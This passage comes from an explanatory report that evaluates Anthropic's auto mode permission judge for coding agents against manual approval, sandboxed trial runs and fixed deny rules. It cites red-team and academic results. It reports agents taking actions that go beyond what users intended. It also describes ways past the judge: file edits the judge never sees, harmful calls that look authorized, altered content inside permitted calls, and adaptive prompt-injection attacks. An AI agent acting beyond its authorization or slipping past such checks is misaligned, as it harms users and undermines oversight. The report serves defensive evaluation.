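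In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to correct this error by changing the judge's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

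At these rates, if *D* of 1,000 calls in a long session are dangerous, the judge should on average block roughly 0.004 × (1,000 − *D*) harmless calls and miss roughly 0.17 × *D* dangerous ones.

| Dangerous calls in 1,000 | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous calls blocked | Dangerous calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 16.6 | 3.4 |

In a session with one dangerous call, about five in six of the judge's blocks are mistakes, so a user who looks into them will soon learn to expect a false alarm. In a session with 20 dangerous calls, about four in five blocks are correct, but at least one dangerous call gets through in 98% of such sessions if the errors are independent. The judge would also block about 20 calls in that session, the number at which Claude Code stops and hands over to the user. A person who caught dangerous calls at the testers' rate of 13.6%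 would miss an average of 0.86 of the one and 17.3 of the 20.

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, to look for attacks the judge missed. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the judge. Its miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Apollo had kept back, the improved judge caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Changing a judge can therefore make it miss attacks it used to catch, a risk that adding an entry to an ordinary blocklist doesn't carry.

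Records of real use also favor the judge over manual approval. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also relies on another model's grading of the harm.

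Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests, but it has been fairly frank about their limits. In March, it wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still recommended personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Harder tests from outside

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous jobs that made the user's aim clear but not how far the agent should go. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed anything never reached the judge, because they were edits to files in the project folder. When an agent couldn't find the usual tool for a cleanup, it often got the same effect by editing a file. This is an old problem with allowlists, where a category approved as harmless, in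 this case file edits, includes some actions that aren't.

Even among the 160 actions that reached the judge, it missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The tests date from April, before Anthropic's later improvements, and they concentrate on the judge's known weakness, deciding what a vague request authorizes. The 70.3% is compatible with the 17% because the two come from different mixes of actions. A firm whose staff give vague instructions should probably expect a miss rate between those two figures.

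A judge that reads only the command can also fail because the command doesn't show what will happen. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, while in another it deletes the source code, because the command takes its instructions from a file in the project.

Caper is a gate that runs each command in a sandbox first, records what it changed and shows a summary to a judge. If the judge blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. To test it, researchers hid harmful behavior inside tools that the user had asked the agent to run, and paired each dangerous task with one in which the same tool was harmless. The summary reduced the share of harmless tasks that the judge blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%. With the summary, the judge also blocked the harmful command in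 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

On the same dangerous tasks, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's built-in judge. Both judges ran on an OpenAI model and the agent ran on another company's, so these figures compare the designs and don't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. Wu and colleagues didn't test an adaptive adversary, who might write a program that behaves well until the trial run ends. A trial run also works only for effects that a computer can undo, so an office agent can't make a trial payment to see whether the recipient is a fraudster.

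### A blocklist of meanings

Unlike an entry in an ordinary blocklist, a judge's rule against leaking data covers every way of writing the command, including ones nobody has thought of. Gaps like the 200 missing entries that Chen and Lin counted for reading files therefore don't arise in the same form. But an action that matches no rule still runs unless the judge classifies it as seriously dangerous, just as an unlisted command runs under a blocklist.

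The judge checks the block rules first, and the user's intent matters mainly for actions that match one of them. This limits the effect of Anthropic's instruction to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, although as written that instruction is a refusal by default.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about how the judge behaves. The team generated thousands of calls that AgentDojo's harmless tasks didn't need, such as a payment to the wrong account, and recorded which of them each gate would permit. Most tests record only what an agent attempts. The team weighted the generated calls by harm, from 1 for reading something unnecessary to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people.

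Auto mode permitted 30% of the unneeded calls, weighted by danger. An allowlist of the tool names each task required would have permitted 36%, while the gates that write rules or a plan for each task permitted between 9% and 13%. Without the weights, auto mode permitted 54%, so it blocked dangerous calls more often than harmless ones. A blocklist of meanings should produce this pattern, since it checks whether an action is harmful and not whether the task needs it.

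The same default means that auto mode rarely blocks legitimate work. It refused at most 8 of 316 calls that the agent was entitled to make, and reduced the share of completed tasks by only 3.4 percentage points. AC4A, a gate that enforces permissions written for each task, reduced it by 35 points or more. But a gate can be stricter than auto mode without reducing task completion. In one configuration, Progent left about a third as much open as auto mode and didn't reduce the share of completed tasks.

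Auto mode's score is less certain than the others because the researchers needed the agent to propose each call, and it sometimes wouldn't. When they put the instruction to make a call in the user's message, auto mode permitted every call they presented. That is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but it means auto mode offers little protection to a user whom a fraudster has persuaded to give the instruction.

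### Attackers who study the judge

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (requests designed to make a model break its own rules). Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Four of the defenses were separate models that screen text for attacks. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario the team evaluated. When the researchers compared the human attackers with an automated search on a subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

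Auto mode wasn't among the 12 defenses tested. The four screening models resemble its scanner for planted instructions more than its judge. An attacker can't address the judge directly because it never sees the planted text, so the attacker has to get the agent to propose a harmful call that looks like something the user wanted. That is harder, but the judge's known misses come from misjudging what the user wanted. Nasr and colleagues also assumed attackers with far more computing power than most people who send fake invoices would use.

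The study weakens the case for reading Anthropic's results as evidence that auto mode can withstand attacks adapted to it. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed injections were not adapted to auto mode, and most of the 12 defenses had also looked nearly perfect against attacks of that kind. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that an outside researcher reported in August 2026 that attacks on auto mode succeeded 60–80% of the time in small samples, and that the response to the report recommended operating-system isolation and control of network connections.

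### What fixed rules still add

A deny rule blocks every call it matches, however persuasive the agent or the user's message may be. A model-based judge that catches 89% of dangerous commands misses the other 11%. Even the judge's hard denials can fail, because a model still has to recognize that an action belongs to the forbidden category.

Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it, and let a model-based judge decide on the rest, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. The deny rules miss unusual ways of writing those commands, but the judge may catch them. This setup is also more realistic than approval prompts for agents that run overnight, as Nuro's do, because nobody is awake to answer.

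Practitioners can often say what belongs on such a short list. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same about full administrator rights. A user who clicks through prompts all day may grant either by accident, but a deny rule or sandbox limit still applies when the user isn't paying attention. A sandbox also limits the damage when the judge wrongly allows an action.

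A model-based judge is more useful where a fixed rule has nothing to check. Most of the attacks that got past Sapien put harmful content into a permitted call, such as an interview report in which a rejection was changed to a recommendation to hire. A model can notice the change by comparing the report with the original feedback. Auto mode's judge couldn't, because it doesn't see what the agent has read. A firm that wanted this check would have to show the judge the feedback and accept that an attacker might have written part of it.
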